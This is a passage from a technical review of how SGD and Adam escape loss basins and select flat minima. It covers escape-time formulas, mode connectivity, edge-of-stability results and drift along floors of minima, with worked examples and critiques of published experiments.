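To test whether real networks behave this way, Zhou and colleagues trained fully connected networks with SGD and Adam, tracking accuracy and the estimated tail index. The networks had nine layers for MNIST and seven for CIFAR-10, with 512 units per layer. With SGD, the index fell quickly for the first 1,000 steps on MNIST and the first 150 on CIFAR-10, while accuracy rose slowly. When the index reached its lowest value, accuracy dropped suddenly, then improved quickly. This pattern did not appear with Adam. The two optimisers had similar tail indices for most of training, but SGD's was much lower at some steps.

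Zhou and colleagues interpret the drop in accuracy as a jump from one basin to another. As evidence, they plotted the loss along the straight line between the parameters before and after the drop, at steps 1,000 and 2,000 on MNIST and steps 150 and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. A reviewer noticed that the loss fell and then rose along this line, whereas a barrier would make it rise and then fall. Zhou and colleagues replied that the loss falls to the foot of the barrier, climbs it and falls again, and that the last fall was not visible because the final loss is so much smaller. They promised to redraw the plot. Even a clear peak would be weak evidence of a jump between basins, because a curved path with no barrier may connect the same two points.

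The timing also fits the theorem badly, because the episode came early, when accuracy was still low, while the theorem describes an optimiser that has settled near a minimum and stays there until a rare long jump. An unstable learning rate could equally cause an early drop in accuracy, and SGD's higher rate would then explain why Adam did not show one.

Malladi and colleagues repeat the objection that Gaussian noise can also produce such low tail indices. They also simulated their SDE for adaptive optimisers, which has no heavy tails, on image and language tasks, and its test accuracy closely matched that of the real optimisers. They conclude that heavy-tailed noise, if present, is not crucial for good generalisation. This result removes the main reason for including jumps in the explanation, since Zhou and colleagues introduced them to account for a difference in test accuracy. It does not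 prove that the escapes match too.

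## The Gaussian argument that Adam is less selective

The analysis of heavy-tailed noise gave little general support to the claim that Adam escapes more slowly than SGD, but it did suggest that adaptive scaling weakens the preference for flat basins. Xie and colleagues derive a weaker preference under Gaussian noise as well. The logarithm of the escape time is inversely proportional to the curvature of the minimum for SGD, but only to the square root of the curvature for Adam. They also find that Adam moves away from saddle points faster than SGD, which they offer as the reason it trains faster.

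### From curvature to its square root

Near a minimum, Adam's divisor is roughly the size of the gradient noise, which is $\sqrt{h/B}$ along a direction of curvature $h$ if the noise covariance is $H/B$. Along that direction Adam therefore behaves like SGD with the learning rate

$$\hat\eta=\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{h/B}}=\eta\sqrt{\frac Bh}.$$

Putting $\hat\eta$ in place of $\eta$ in SGD's exponent gives Adam's:

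$$\frac{2B\,\Delta L}{\hat\eta\,h}=\frac{2\,\Delta L}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac Bh}.$$

SGD's exponent contains $B/h$ and Adam's contains $\sqrt{B/h}$. In a steep basin the noise is stronger, which helps both optimisers escape, but Adam also takes shorter steps there, so it benefits less.

Adam's full escape time also depends on the saddle:

$$\bar\tau=\pi\left[\sqrt{1+\frac{4\eta\sqrt{B|h_b|}}{1-\beta_1}}+1\right]\frac{|\det(H_a^{-1}H_b)|^{1/4}}{|h_b|}\;e^{K},$$

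$$K=\frac{2\sqrt B\,\Delta L}{\eta}\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{h_a}}+\frac{1-s}{\sqrt{|h_b|}}\right).$$

As in the SGD formula, $s$ is the fraction of the climb over which the noise stays as strong as it is at the minimum. Each step now counts as $\hat\eta$ units of time.

Under this noise, SGD spreads equally far around a minimum whatever its curvature. Adam's position has variance $\eta/(2\sqrt{Bh})$, so it spreads further in flat basins. In the two-basin example, at a learning rate of 0.032, Adam's standard deviation is 0.022 in the sharp basin and 0.040 in the flat one. The edge of the flat basin is then 8 standard deviations from the minimum for Adam and 14 for SGD.

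### The idealised Adam

The derivation treats $v$ as the full matrix of average products of gradient components, $\mathbb E[gg^\top]$. Its inverse square root rescales the gradient separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. Adam stores only the diagonal of this matrix, so it rescales the gradient separately for each weight.

The two versions agree when the steep directions coincide with individual weights, but can differ a lot otherwise. For example, a model with 1,000 parameters might have two basins whose steepest directions have curvature 10 and 1, while all the remaining directions have curvature 0.1. If every eigenvector is spread evenly over the weights, each diagonal entry of the Hessian equals the average curvature, 0.110 in the first basin and 0.101 in the second. Real Adam then takes steps of almost the same size in both basins. Its exponents for leaving through the steepest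 direction differ between the basins by a factor of 9.6, close to SGD's 10, whereas the idealised Adam's differ by a factor of 3.2.

If one basin is steeper than the other by the same factor in every direction, the diagonal rises by that factor too, and real Adam follows the square-root law. The theorem is therefore most reliable when the basins differ in overall scale, and least reliable when they differ only in a few steep directions spread over many weights.

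### Momentum

Adam also steps along an average of past gradients, and Xie and colleagues work out what this contributes on its own. They treat the parameters as a particle with mass and friction. Let $\beta_3$ be the weight of the newest gradient in the running sum, which is 1 in the usual form of SGD with momentum and $1-\beta_1$ in Adam. The exponent is then

$$\frac{2B\,\Delta L}{\eta h}\cdot\frac{1-\beta_1}{\beta_3}.$$

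Momentum therefore has the same effect on the exponent as multiplying the learning rate by $\beta_3/(1-\beta_1)$. With $\beta_1=0.9$, ordinary SGD with momentum at a learning rate of 0.01 has the same exponents as plain SGD at 0.1, which are 10 and 100 in the two-basin example. For Adam's form of momentum, the factor is 1.

Momentum does change the factor in front of the exponential. At an effective learning rate of 0.1, it makes escape from the sharp basin take 3.7 times as long, about 510,000 steps instead of 140,000. The extra factor depends only on the saddle, which the two basins share, so momentum slows escape from the flat basin by the same factor and leaves selectivity unchanged.

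*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* also finds that, in a setting without barriers, momentum does not change which minima SGD or Adam drift towards. However, in a simulation on a simple landscape, *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* finds that $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ influence which basin initially attracts AdamW, an effect that escape-time formulas do not cover.

### The comparison depends on the learning rates

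The table gives the exponents in the two-basin example for $s=1$. The gap between the two exponents is approximately the logarithm of selectivity.

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Exponent, sharp basin | Exponent, flat basin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Adam | 0.032 | 10 | 32 | 22 |
| Adam | 0.0076 | 42 | 132 | 90 |
| Adam | 0.001 | 316 | 1,000 | 684 |

At a learning rate of 0.032, Adam leaves the sharp basin as quickly as SGD with momentum but is far less selective. At its default of 0.001, it will in practice never leave either basin, though if it ran long enough it would be far more selective for the flat one than SGD is. Below about 0.0076, Adam is both slower and more selective than SGD at 0.1. The theorem therefore ranks the optimisers by selectivity only once their learning rates are matched.

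Xie and colleagues' own image experiments use a batch size of 128 and learning rates of 0.1 for SGD with momentum and 0.001 for Adam. With these settings, their formulas give an exponent of $256\,\Delta L/h$ for SGD and about $22{,}600\,\Delta L/\sqrt h$ for Adam. Adam's exponent is larger whenever the curvature $h$ is above about 0.00013, and 88 times larger at a curvature of 1. In that range, their theory implies that Adam takes longer to escape than SGD, the claim by Zhou and colleagues that they set out to replace.

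The two optimisers may not differ visibly at matched learning rates either. A gap of 22 means that Adam stays in the flat basin more than a billion times longer than in the sharp one. Once either optimiser reaches the flat basin, it will stay there for the rest of any real run.

Adam's weaker preference for the flat basin matters more when that basin also has a lower barrier. With $s=1$, SGD stays longer in the flat basin unless the flat basin's barrier is below about 0.005, a tenth of the sharp basin's. For Adam the threshold is about 0.016. If the flat basin's barrier is 0.01, the escape-time exponents for the sharp and flat basins are 10 and 20 under SGD, and 10 and 6.3 under Adam, so SGD would settle in the flat basin and Adam in the sharp one.

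The theorem also assumes that Adam's scaling adjusts instantly to the local noise. But $v$ averages over about 1,000 steps, and a climb out of either basin takes only some tens of steps, so Adam reaches the saddle with the scaling it had at the minimum. In the flat basin, it therefore takes long steps in a region where the noise is ten times stronger, which lowers the basin's exponent from $10+21.6s$ to $3.2+28.5s$ at the matched learning rate. If $s$ is below about 0.24, Adam leaves the flat basin sooner than the sharp one. This would support Xie and colleagues' view that Adam selects poorly, but $s$ is unknown.

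### Saddle points

No barrier holds an optimiser at a saddle, because the loss already falls in some direction. But if the downward curvature is slight, the gradient near the saddle is tiny, and the noise has to move the parameters some way before the gradient takes over. Xie and colleagues start each optimiser exactly at a saddle and calculate how far it moves along a direction of curvature $-|h|$. After $T$ steps, while the gradient is still negligible, the mean squared distance is approximately

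$$\text{SGD: }\;\frac{\eta^2|h|\,T}{B},\qquad\text{Adam: }\;\eta^2T.$$

SGD's noise is weaker in flatter directions, so SGD is slow to leave saddles that are nearly flat. Adam's steps have the same typical size in every direction.

Suppose the curvature is $-0.0001$ and the batch size is 100. After 1,000 steps, SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 is typically about 0.003 from the saddle, and Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 is about 0.03 from it. The distance then grows exponentially, by a factor of $e$ every 100,000 steps for SGD and every 10,000 for Adam. With these learning rates and this batch size, Adam is faster in directions where the curvature is smaller than 0.01 in size, and SGD is faster where it is larger.

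Like SGD's escape formula, the calculation assumes without support that noise near a saddle is proportional to the size of the curvature. If real gradient noise does not shrink in nearly flat directions, SGD's disadvantage is smaller.

Xie and colleagues also say that momentum adds a drift that helps the parameters pass through saddles. At $\beta_1=0.9$, their formula makes this drift equivalent to only five additional steps of noise. Even that seems too high. If the running average starts at its typical size, summing the averaged steps directly gives a mean squared distance about nine steps' worth smaller than without momentum. Adam's advantage at saddles therefore comes from adaptive scaling.

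Adam thus escapes nearly flat saddles faster than SGD but, at matched learning rates, is less selective among minima. Xie and colleagues attribute its fast training to the first property and its test errors to the second.

### The escape experiment

Xie and colleagues tested the square-root law by repeating the Styblinski–Tang experiment that Xie, Sato and Sugiyama had run for SGD. They kept the same starting point, boundary at 0.157 and rescaling of every curvature by $k$. They used batches of 10 and learning rates of 0.0001 for SGD with momentum and 0.03 for Adam.

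For SGD with momentum, the logarithm of the escape time was linear in $1/k$. For Adam, $1/\sqrt k$ fitted better, and the escape time depended much less on sharpness. Both results match the theory.

As in the earlier SGD tests, a change of variable shows that multiplying the sharpness by $k$ is equivalent to multiplying SGD's learning rate by $k$. Adam's steps do not depend on the size of the gradient, so for Adam the factor is $\sqrt k$. Both laws then follow if the logarithm of the escape time is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The function is also a sum of one term per coordinate. Its Hessian is therefore diagonal, so the experiment cannot distinguish the idealised Adam from the real one.

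A more serious problem is that the set-up as described has no ridge. The random shifts that serve as training examples have a variance of 4 in every coordinate, and the training loss is the average over them. Averaging $(\theta-x)^4$ over such shifts adds $24\theta^2$, which outweighs the $-16\theta^2$ that creates the two valleys. The average loss per coordinate is

$$\tfrac12\left(\theta^4+8\theta^2+5\theta\right)+\text{constant},$$

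which has a single minimum near $-0.3$. The runs would slide down to that minimum and then wait for the noise to push them past 0.157, without crossing any barrier. The two scaling laws would appear anyway, because the change of variable does not need a barrier. If the earlier SGD runs on this function used shifts of the same size, they did not cross a ridge either.

### Other SDEs for Adam

Xie and colleagues adapt the SDE for SGD with momentum by substituting Adam's learning rate. Malladi and colleagues call the result heuristic because it has no approximation bound, and *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* makes the same criticism.

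Malladi and colleagues prove such a bound for their own SDE, which treats $m$ and $v$ as separate variables that lag behind the gradient. One step of Adam takes $\eta^2$ units of time in this SDE instead of $\eta$. The bound implies that if the batch size and both $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$ grow by a factor $\kappa$, and $\eta$ grows by $\sqrt\kappa$, training will follow the same path in $1/\kappa$ as many steps. Xie and colleagues' formula agrees with this scaling rule. The exponent depends on $\sqrt B/\eta$, which stays the same under the rule, as does the bracket in front, and the number of steps to escape falls by a factor of exactly $\kappa$.

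The rule also works fairly well in practice. When Malladi and colleagues used it to increase the batch size from 256 to 8,192 for two image networks on CIFAR-10, test accuracy changed by at most 3 points. This supports the view that $\sqrt B/\eta$ is the right combination of settings for Adam, although test accuracy is only indirect evidence about escape.

The proof lets the learning rate go to zero while the gradient noise grows as $1/\eta$. Adam's exponent then stays constant, so escapes can happen within a fixed stretch of time, unlike in the corresponding limit for SGD. But the bound applies to averages of smooth functions of the parameters, not to first exits, and its constant may grow quickly with the length of time. *A Stochastic--Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) takes a different limit, with a small learning rate and a large batch, in which Adam's exponent grows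 without bound and escapes disappear. Which limit better describes a real run depends on its batch size and learning rate.

*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* does not need the noise to dominate the gradient. Its simulations follow the loss of several small networks, including a residual network and a transformer, more closely than the SDE of Malladi and colleagues does. For Adam near a minimum with constant noise covariance $\Sigma$, it gives the long-run covariance of the parameters as

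$$\tfrac{\eta}{2}\,H^{-1}\Sigma^{1/2}.$$

With $\Sigma=H/B$, this is $\eta/(2\sqrt{Bh})$ in each direction, exactly the spread that leads to the square-root law. With AdamW, a weight decay of 0.01 would change it by about 0.1% or less in either basin of the example. The square root is therefore well supported inside a basin, where the loss is close to a parabola, but it has no comparable support on the climb to the saddle, where curvature and noise both change.

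The point from which Adam starts to climb out of a basin is also uncertain. *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (2026) notes that on some stochastic problems Adam typically settles where its own average step is zero, and the gradient need not be zero there. Skewed noise can cause this because a rare large gradient increases the number that Adam divides it by. The effect should be small when $v$ averages over 1,000 steps. In *On the Convergence of Continuous-Time AdamW* (2026), the average squared gradient can vary along directions in which the loss is flat, so Adam's scaling can change even where the loss does not.

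*Optimization Hyper-parameter Laws for Large Language Models* replaces the mean escape time with the probability that the parameters are still near a minimum after a given time, which is closer to what matters in a run of fixed length. It does this for both SGD and Adam, and starts Adam with $v$ equal to the diagonal of the noise covariance, as in the real algorithm.

### Selection without escape

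A square root also appears in a mechanism that doesn't involve crossing a barrier. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* studies optimisers after they reach a connected set of minima, as they drift along it for about $1/\eta^2$ steps. When the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, SGD drifts towards minima with a small sum of curvatures, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, while Adam reduces the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries, $\mathrm{tr}(\mathrm{Diag}(H)^{1/2})$. The proof uses Adam's actual diagonal scaling and lets $v$ change slowly.

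Adam favours different minima from SGD, so its preference is not simply a weaker version of SGD's. For example, one minimum might have diagonal entries 10 and 0, and another 5 and 4. The sums are 10 and 9, so SGD favours the second. The sums of square roots are 3.2 and 4.2, so Adam favours the first, where the curvature is concentrated in one weight. This can help or hurt. In a sparse regression problem, where only a few inputs matter, Adam recovered the true solution from less data than SGD. In a matrix factorisation problem, it did not outperform SGD.

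*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) argues more generally that each optimiser favours minima that are flat in its own units. It measured curvature relative to the Fisher information matrix in a small network on CIFAR-10, and found that Adam's solution was flatter than SGD's (about 227,000 against 386,000) but slightly less accurate. So whether Adam finds sharper minima than SGD depends partly on how sharpness is measured.

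### Optimisers built on the theory

Xie and colleagues used their results to design Adai (adaptive inertia), which adapts the amount of momentum for each parameter and leaves the learning rate alone. Its momentum coefficient for parameter $i$ is

$$\beta_{1,i}=1-0.1\,\frac{\hat v_i}{\text{mean}(\hat v)},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 0.999. A parameter with an average squared gradient gets the usual 0.9, one with ten times the average gets no momentum, and one with a hundredth of the average gets 0.999. Each gradient still moves its parameter by the same total amount as in plain SGD. Since momentum doesn't affect the exponent once the learning rate accounts for it, Adai has SGD's exponents, and it should be as selective as SGD.

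In the Styblinski–Tang experiment, Adai's escape times depended on sharpness in the same way as those of SGD with momentum, and Adai escaped slightly faster. Xie and colleagues also trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and found that the largest Hessian eigenvalues were clearly smaller with Adai than with SGD or Adam. Their theory explains the difference from Adam at matched learning rates, but it doesn't explain why Adai should find flatter minima than SGD.

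Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Adam and its Inverse Counterpart to Enhance Generalization*, go further and reverse Adam's scaling. Their InvAdam multiplies the averaged gradient by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ where Adam divides by it. The effective learning rate becomes $\eta\sqrt{h/B}$, and the exponent becomes

$$\frac{2\,\Delta L}{\eta}\left(\frac Bh\right)^{3/2}.$$

In the two-basin example, a learning rate of 0.32 gives InvAdam an exponent of 10 in the sharp basin and 316 in the flat one, which makes it much more selective than SGD. As with Adam, the comparison with SGD holds only at matched learning rates.

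InvAdam alone failed to train an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, so Shi and colleagues developed DualAdam, which starts with InvAdam's step and shifts linearly to Adam's over the first 12,500 of about 78,000 steps. DualAdam reached 75.3% test accuracy on that task, compared with 72.6% for Adam, and 73.3% against 70.1% for a 50-layer network on ImageNet. The minima it found on CIFAR-100 also had smaller Hessian eigenvalues than Adam's. The comparisons include several variants of Adam but not plain SGD, so they do not show whether reversing Adam's scaling closes the generalisation gap between Adam and SGD.

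Another, simpler explanation for the gains is learning-rate warm-up, which is common practice. In a network with millions of weights, the gradient of a single weight is usually far below 1. If $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is 0.01, InvAdam's step is 10,000 times shorter than Adam's at the same learning rate. DualAdam then amounts to Adam with a learning rate that rises steadily from zero over the first 12,500 steps.

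The other results fit this reading. Shi and colleagues attribute InvAdam's failure to steps that are too long, but its training loss stayed at 4.58, close to the 4.61 of a network that guesses evenly among 100 classes, as one would expect if the weights had hardly moved. When they ran InvAdam alone for 10, 30 or 50 passes through the data before switching abruptly to Adam, accuracy was 71.3%, 69.0% and 67.0%, all below plain Adam's. If InvAdam had found flatter basins in those early passes, some of the benefit should have survived the switch. A comparison with Adam under an equally long warm-up would separate the two explanations.

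## Whether training crosses barriers at all

Every escape formula assumes that the optimiser has settled in a basin and stays there until noise carries it over a barrier. Premise 1 is that training works this way, and premise 4, that SGD ends in flatter minima than Adam within a normal run, depends on it. Experiments on large networks give reasons to doubt both premises, and an optimiser can also reach flatter minima without crossing a barrier.

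### Low-loss paths between trained networks

When two copies of a network are trained from different random starting weights, the loss is usually very high near the middle of the straight line between the two solutions. The barrier between them may be lower, because its height is the height of the lowest pass, and the straight line need not go near that pass.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, 2018) searched for a path between two trained networks that kept the highest loss as low as possible. They placed a chain of intermediate networks along the straight line between the two and trained each one, using only the part of the gradient at right angles to the chain. Wherever the loss between two neighbours was too high, they inserted another network. For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the highest loss on the path fell by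 a factor of five in the first 4,000 steps and roughly halved again when they cut the learning rate.

They repeated this with ten solutions for each of several residual and densely connected networks, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Along the final paths, the training loss stayed close to its value at the ends, and the test error rose slightly. The solutions at the two ends were different, since at most 70% of the test images that one misclassified were also misclassified by the other. Draxler and colleagues concluded that the minima are points in a single connected region of low loss. Garipov and colleagues independently reported the same finding in 2018. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026), Garipov and colleagues needed only simple curves, such as a line with a few bends.

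Draxler and colleagues mention earlier work that found high barriers in a network with three hidden neurons, but these barriers disappeared as the network got wider. The clearest tests of the escape formulas used networks with a few hundred parameters, so they may have measured barriers that larger networks don't have.

*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to language models. The experiments used GPT-2-style models of about 30 million parameters, trained on five text datasets for 15,000 steps each. Two such models can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so their neurons, attention heads and internal coordinates have to be aligned before they are compared. The table gives the largest rise in validation loss between two aligned models, as a range over the five datasets. Muon is a newer optimiser that rescales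 whole weight matrices instead of single weights.

| Both models trained with | Straight line | Line with one trained bend |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.26 to 0.45 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Muon | 0.18 to 0.43 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

They also joined an AdamW solution to a Muon solution, using models of about 50 million parameters. The evaluation loss was 3.51 at one end, 3.48 at the other, and at most 3.55 at the points they report in between.

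Other groups have found such paths in other models. Yao and colleagues connected separately trained image generators, and did the same for models that match images to captions. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) connected networks that had learned addition modulo 97. Along the path, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and the accuracy above 99.85%, with little variation over ten repeats.

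The remaining bumps are large enough to matter in the escape formulas. In the two-basin example, a barrier of 0.05 keeps SGD in its basin for 140,000 steps. But 0.05 is only an upper bound on the barrier between two language models, because a path with more bends might have a lower peak. It is also a rise in validation loss, whereas the optimiser moves on the training loss.

Two solutions joined by a low-loss path can also be separate in practice, because the optimiser may never find the path. The path searches start with both ends and can move the whole chain of models between them, while SGD uses only the gradient at its current point. When Yao and colleagues replaced Adam with SGD in their search, SGD often failed to bring the intermediate models back to low loss. In Kramers' formula, a pass that is narrow compared with the basin also slows escape, even if the pass is low.

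The word "basin" means something different in some work on large language models. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) perturbed the weights in random directions. Performance hardly changed within a certain distance and collapsed beyond it, and this distance grew with model size. In the worst directions, the loss rose sharply at once. Their basin is a region of nearly constant performance, and its edge need not be a barrier separating it from another minimum.

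### When a run commits to a region

If noise regularly carried SGD from one well to another, two runs that start from the same checkpoint but see different batches would often end in different wells. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a network for $k$ steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and random image distortions. They measured the error along the straight line between the two final sets of weights, and counted the copies as connected if the error rose by less than two percentage points. Each figure is an average over nine combinations of starting weights and data order.

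For all but the smallest network, copies made at the start of training ended far apart, and error at points between them rose as high as that of random guessing. Copies made a little later stayed connected.

| Network | Dataset | Connected from |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

These figures are for test error. On training error, ResNet-50 became connected later, and Inception-v3 did not become connected at any point tested. Later copies trained for less time, but this does not explain the pattern, because the results on the two CIFAR-10 networks were the same when every copy got a full-length run.

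Training on CIFAR-10 therefore probably crosses few barriers after the first few per cent of steps. ResNet-20 committed at step 2,000 and then trained for another 30,000 steps at the full learning rate of 0.1. If the mean escape time had been 30,000 steps, the chance that neither copy escaped in that time would have been 14%. Either escapes were much rarer than that, or the copies escaped to points that a straight line still connects without crossing a barrier. In both cases, escape over a barrier can't explain differences between the outcomes of late training.

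Before that point, the noise clearly affects where a run ends, but it doesn't have to push the parameters over a barrier. While the loss is still far above the height of a ridge, a run can pass from one side to the other on its way down. If basins are defined by noise-free descent, such a run has left one basin for another. But Kramers' calculation doesn't apply to it, because the run never settled at the bottom of the first basin.

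The same distinction matters for interpreting the experiments in which Yang and colleagues removed SGD's noise partway through training. The later they removed it, the flatter the final minimum and the lower the test loss, until removing it later no longer changed the outcome. They interpret this as SGD hopping between valleys. The results are good evidence that the noise steers early training towards flatter regions, but they do not show that the loss rose during a hop.

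Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018), in *A Walk with SGD*, looked for barriers directly. After each SGD step, they computed the full training loss at ten points between the old and new parameters, and counted a barrier if the loss at any of these points was higher than at both ends. The table gives the number of barriers in an epoch (one pass through the data) of 450 steps.

| Network | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 25 | Epoch 100 |
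|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 23 |
| Fully connected network on MNIST | 0 | 3 | 5 | – |

The few barriers that SGD crossed in VGG-11 were low compared with the loss at the time. Along most steps the loss fell and then rose again, so SGD was jumping between the walls of a valley, some way above the floor. It passed above bumps in the floor. Xing and colleagues suggest that a large learning rate helps because it keeps the parameters high enough to avoid these bumps.

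This count can miss crossings. If a step crosses a gentle ridge in one direction and a steep valley in another, the steep direction dominates, and the loss along the step still looks like a bowl. Even so, the result fits poorly with the idea that the optimiser sits near a minimum and occasionally climbs out.

### Steps that overshoot

SGD can also leave a sharp region because its steps are too long for the curvature. On a parabola of curvature $h$, a noise-free step from a distance $x_t$ gives

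$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta h)\,x_t.$$

The distance shrinks only if $|1-\eta h|<1$, which means

$$h<\frac2\eta.$$

Above this threshold, each step lands on the other side of the minimum and farther away than before. In the two-basin example, the threshold is 20 at a learning rate of 0.1, so both basins are stable. At a learning rate of 0.3, it falls to 6.7. Each step in the sharp basin then multiplies the displacement by $-2$, so a displacement of 0.001 doubles in size at every step and passes the edge at 0.1 after seven steps. In the flat basin the factor is 0.7, and the parameters settle. The escape from the sharp basin involves no noise and does not depend on the barrier height.

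Random batches lower the threshold. Lei Wu, Chao Ma and Weinan E worked this out in 2018 for minima that all training examples share. Suppose that the curvature of a single example's loss varies with standard deviation $s$ around the mean $h$. The curvature of a batch then has variance $s^2/B$, and in one step the mean squared distance from the minimum grows by the factor

$$(1-\eta h)^2+\frac{\eta^2s^2}{B}.$$

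This is at most 1 if

$$h+\frac{s^2}{Bh}\le\frac2\eta.$$

Suppose all the curvature comes from one example in a hundred. Then $s$ is about $10h$, and the condition becomes $h\,(1+100/B)\le2/\eta$. The next table gives the largest stable curvature at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Batch size | Largest stable curvature | Sharp basin (10) | Flat basin (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch | 20 | Stable | Stable |
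| 100 | 10 | At the limit | Stable |
| 25 | 4 | Unstable | Stable |
| 10 | 1.8 | Unstable | Stable |

Small batches and large learning rates therefore exclude sharp minima directly. The escape formulas could reproduce this pattern only if we assume that large-batch runs end before they reach their long-run distribution. The instability explanation doesn't need this assumption, and it also accounts for exits within about 10 steps, such as those Wu, Wang and Su observed.

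A neural network's loss is not a parabola, and overshooting usually doesn't throw the parameters far away. A loss with two parameters shows why:

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12\,h(y)\,x^2.$$

In the loss $L(x,y)=\tfrac12h(y)x^2$, with $h(y)>0$, every point with $x=0$ is a minimum. These minima form a flat valley floor along $y$, and the curvature of the walls, $h(y)$, varies along it. The gradient in the $y$ direction, $\tfrac12h'(y)x^2$, is zero on the floor. When overshooting makes $x$ large, descent moves $y$ towards smaller curvature until $h$ falls below $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the oscillation dies down. The parameters end at a flatter minimum on the same floor without crossing a ridge.

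### Thresholds measured in networks

Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that networks trained with full-batch gradient descent reach this threshold by themselves. As *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) recounts, the largest Hessian eigenvalue climbs during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then stays there, while the loss fluctuates from step to step but falls over longer stretches. Cohen and colleagues called this the edge of stability, and saw it across many architectures, datasets and loss functions. However, *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that curvature rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the learning rate allows it to grow.

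In this regime the learning rate sets the sharpness of the solution, and halving the learning rate roughly doubles the final sharpness. The procedure has no gradient noise, so it has no escapes of the kind Kramers described.

Adam has a threshold of its own, which Cohen and colleagues reported in 2022. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives it as

$$\lambda_{\max}\!\left(P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}\right)=\frac2\eta\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1},$$

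where $P$ is the diagonal matrix of Adam's divisors. The left-hand side is the largest curvature after adaptive scaling. With $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\eta=0.001$ the threshold is 38,000. If every divisor is 0.001, that allows an ordinary curvature of 38. If the divisors are 0.01, it allows 380.

Adam can therefore move into regions of higher curvature as long as its divisors grow too, whereas full-batch gradient descent cannot, because its threshold applies to the ordinary curvature. This is one way Adam can end in sharper minima than SGD, by the usual measures of sharpness, without any difference in escape speed or selectivity.

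Until recently the evidence came mostly from small networks and full-batch training. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 43 to 787 million parameters with AdamW and tested them at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss of every batch with its local quadratic approximation and simulated training on it at a range of learning rates. The critical learning rate is the smallest at which the simulation diverged.

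At many checkpoints the critical learning rate was close to the actual one. In one of their examples the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times. There were exceptions:

- After a large enough cut in the learning rate, training stayed in the stable range for the rest of the run.
- With small batches it was also stable after the early phase. For their smallest model on web text, a batch size of 256 was below the edge for most of training, while 512 and 1,024 were at it.
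- With a peak learning rate of 0.04, the critical learning rate was only about a tenth of the actual one, and the final loss was worse.

Instability therefore often limits curvature in language-model training, but something else must keep curvature down in small-batch runs, where the learning rate is below its critical value.

Cai and colleagues also found a problem for premise 1. At the checkpoints they tested, the Hessian typically had negative eigenvalues, even late in training. These were small, at most about a tenth the size of the largest positive eigenvalue after the learning-rate warm-up, but a quadratic approximation with any negative curvature has no minimum, so they had to cancel the negative part before running simulations. Kramers' derivation assumes that the model is near the bottom of a bowl, and these results imply that a language model in training usually isn't.

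### Drift along a floor of minima

The two-parameter loss $\tfrac12h(y)x^2$ also shows how noise can find flatter minima without any overshooting. Gradient noise keeps $x$ away from zero. If the noise variance is $\alpha h$, proportional to the curvature, then $x^2$ averages $\eta\alpha/2$ for small learning rates. Putting this into the gradient along $y$ gives an average movement per step of

$$\Delta y=-\frac{\eta^2\alpha}{4}\,h'(y).$$

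SGD thus slides along the floor towards smaller curvature. The movement is proportional to $\eta^2$, so it takes about $1/\eta^2$ steps to get anywhere.

Suppose the curvature falls evenly from 10 to 1 along a stretch of floor of length 1. With the settings of the two-basin example, $\eta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1/B=0.01$, SGD moves about 0.0002 per step and covers the stretch in about 4,400 steps. It needs 140,000 steps to leave the sharp basin over a barrier of 0.05. If a connected floor leads to the flat minimum, SGD therefore gets there much faster by drifting along it than by crossing the barrier.

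Li, Wang and Arora proved the general version in 2021, for losses whose minima form a smooth connected surface. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* reports that SGD gets close to this surface within roughly $1/\eta$ steps, up to a logarithmic factor, and then starts to drift. Ordinary SDE approximations are reliable only up to about that point, so they miss the drift.

The theory requires noise that persists on the basin floor. The clearest case is label noise, where training adds a fresh random error to the target at every step. Without this noise, a network that fits its data perfectly has no gradient noise, and the drift stops.

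For Adam, the calculation on the two-parameter loss changes in one place. Adam divides the learning rate along $x$ by the size of the noise, $\sqrt{\alpha h}$, so $x^2$ averages $\eta\sqrt\alpha/(2\sqrt h)$. The average gradient along $y$ is then

$$\tfrac12h'(y)\cdot\frac{\eta\sqrt\alpha}{2\sqrt h}=\frac{\eta\sqrt\alpha}{2}\,\frac{d}{dy}\sqrt{h(y)}.$$

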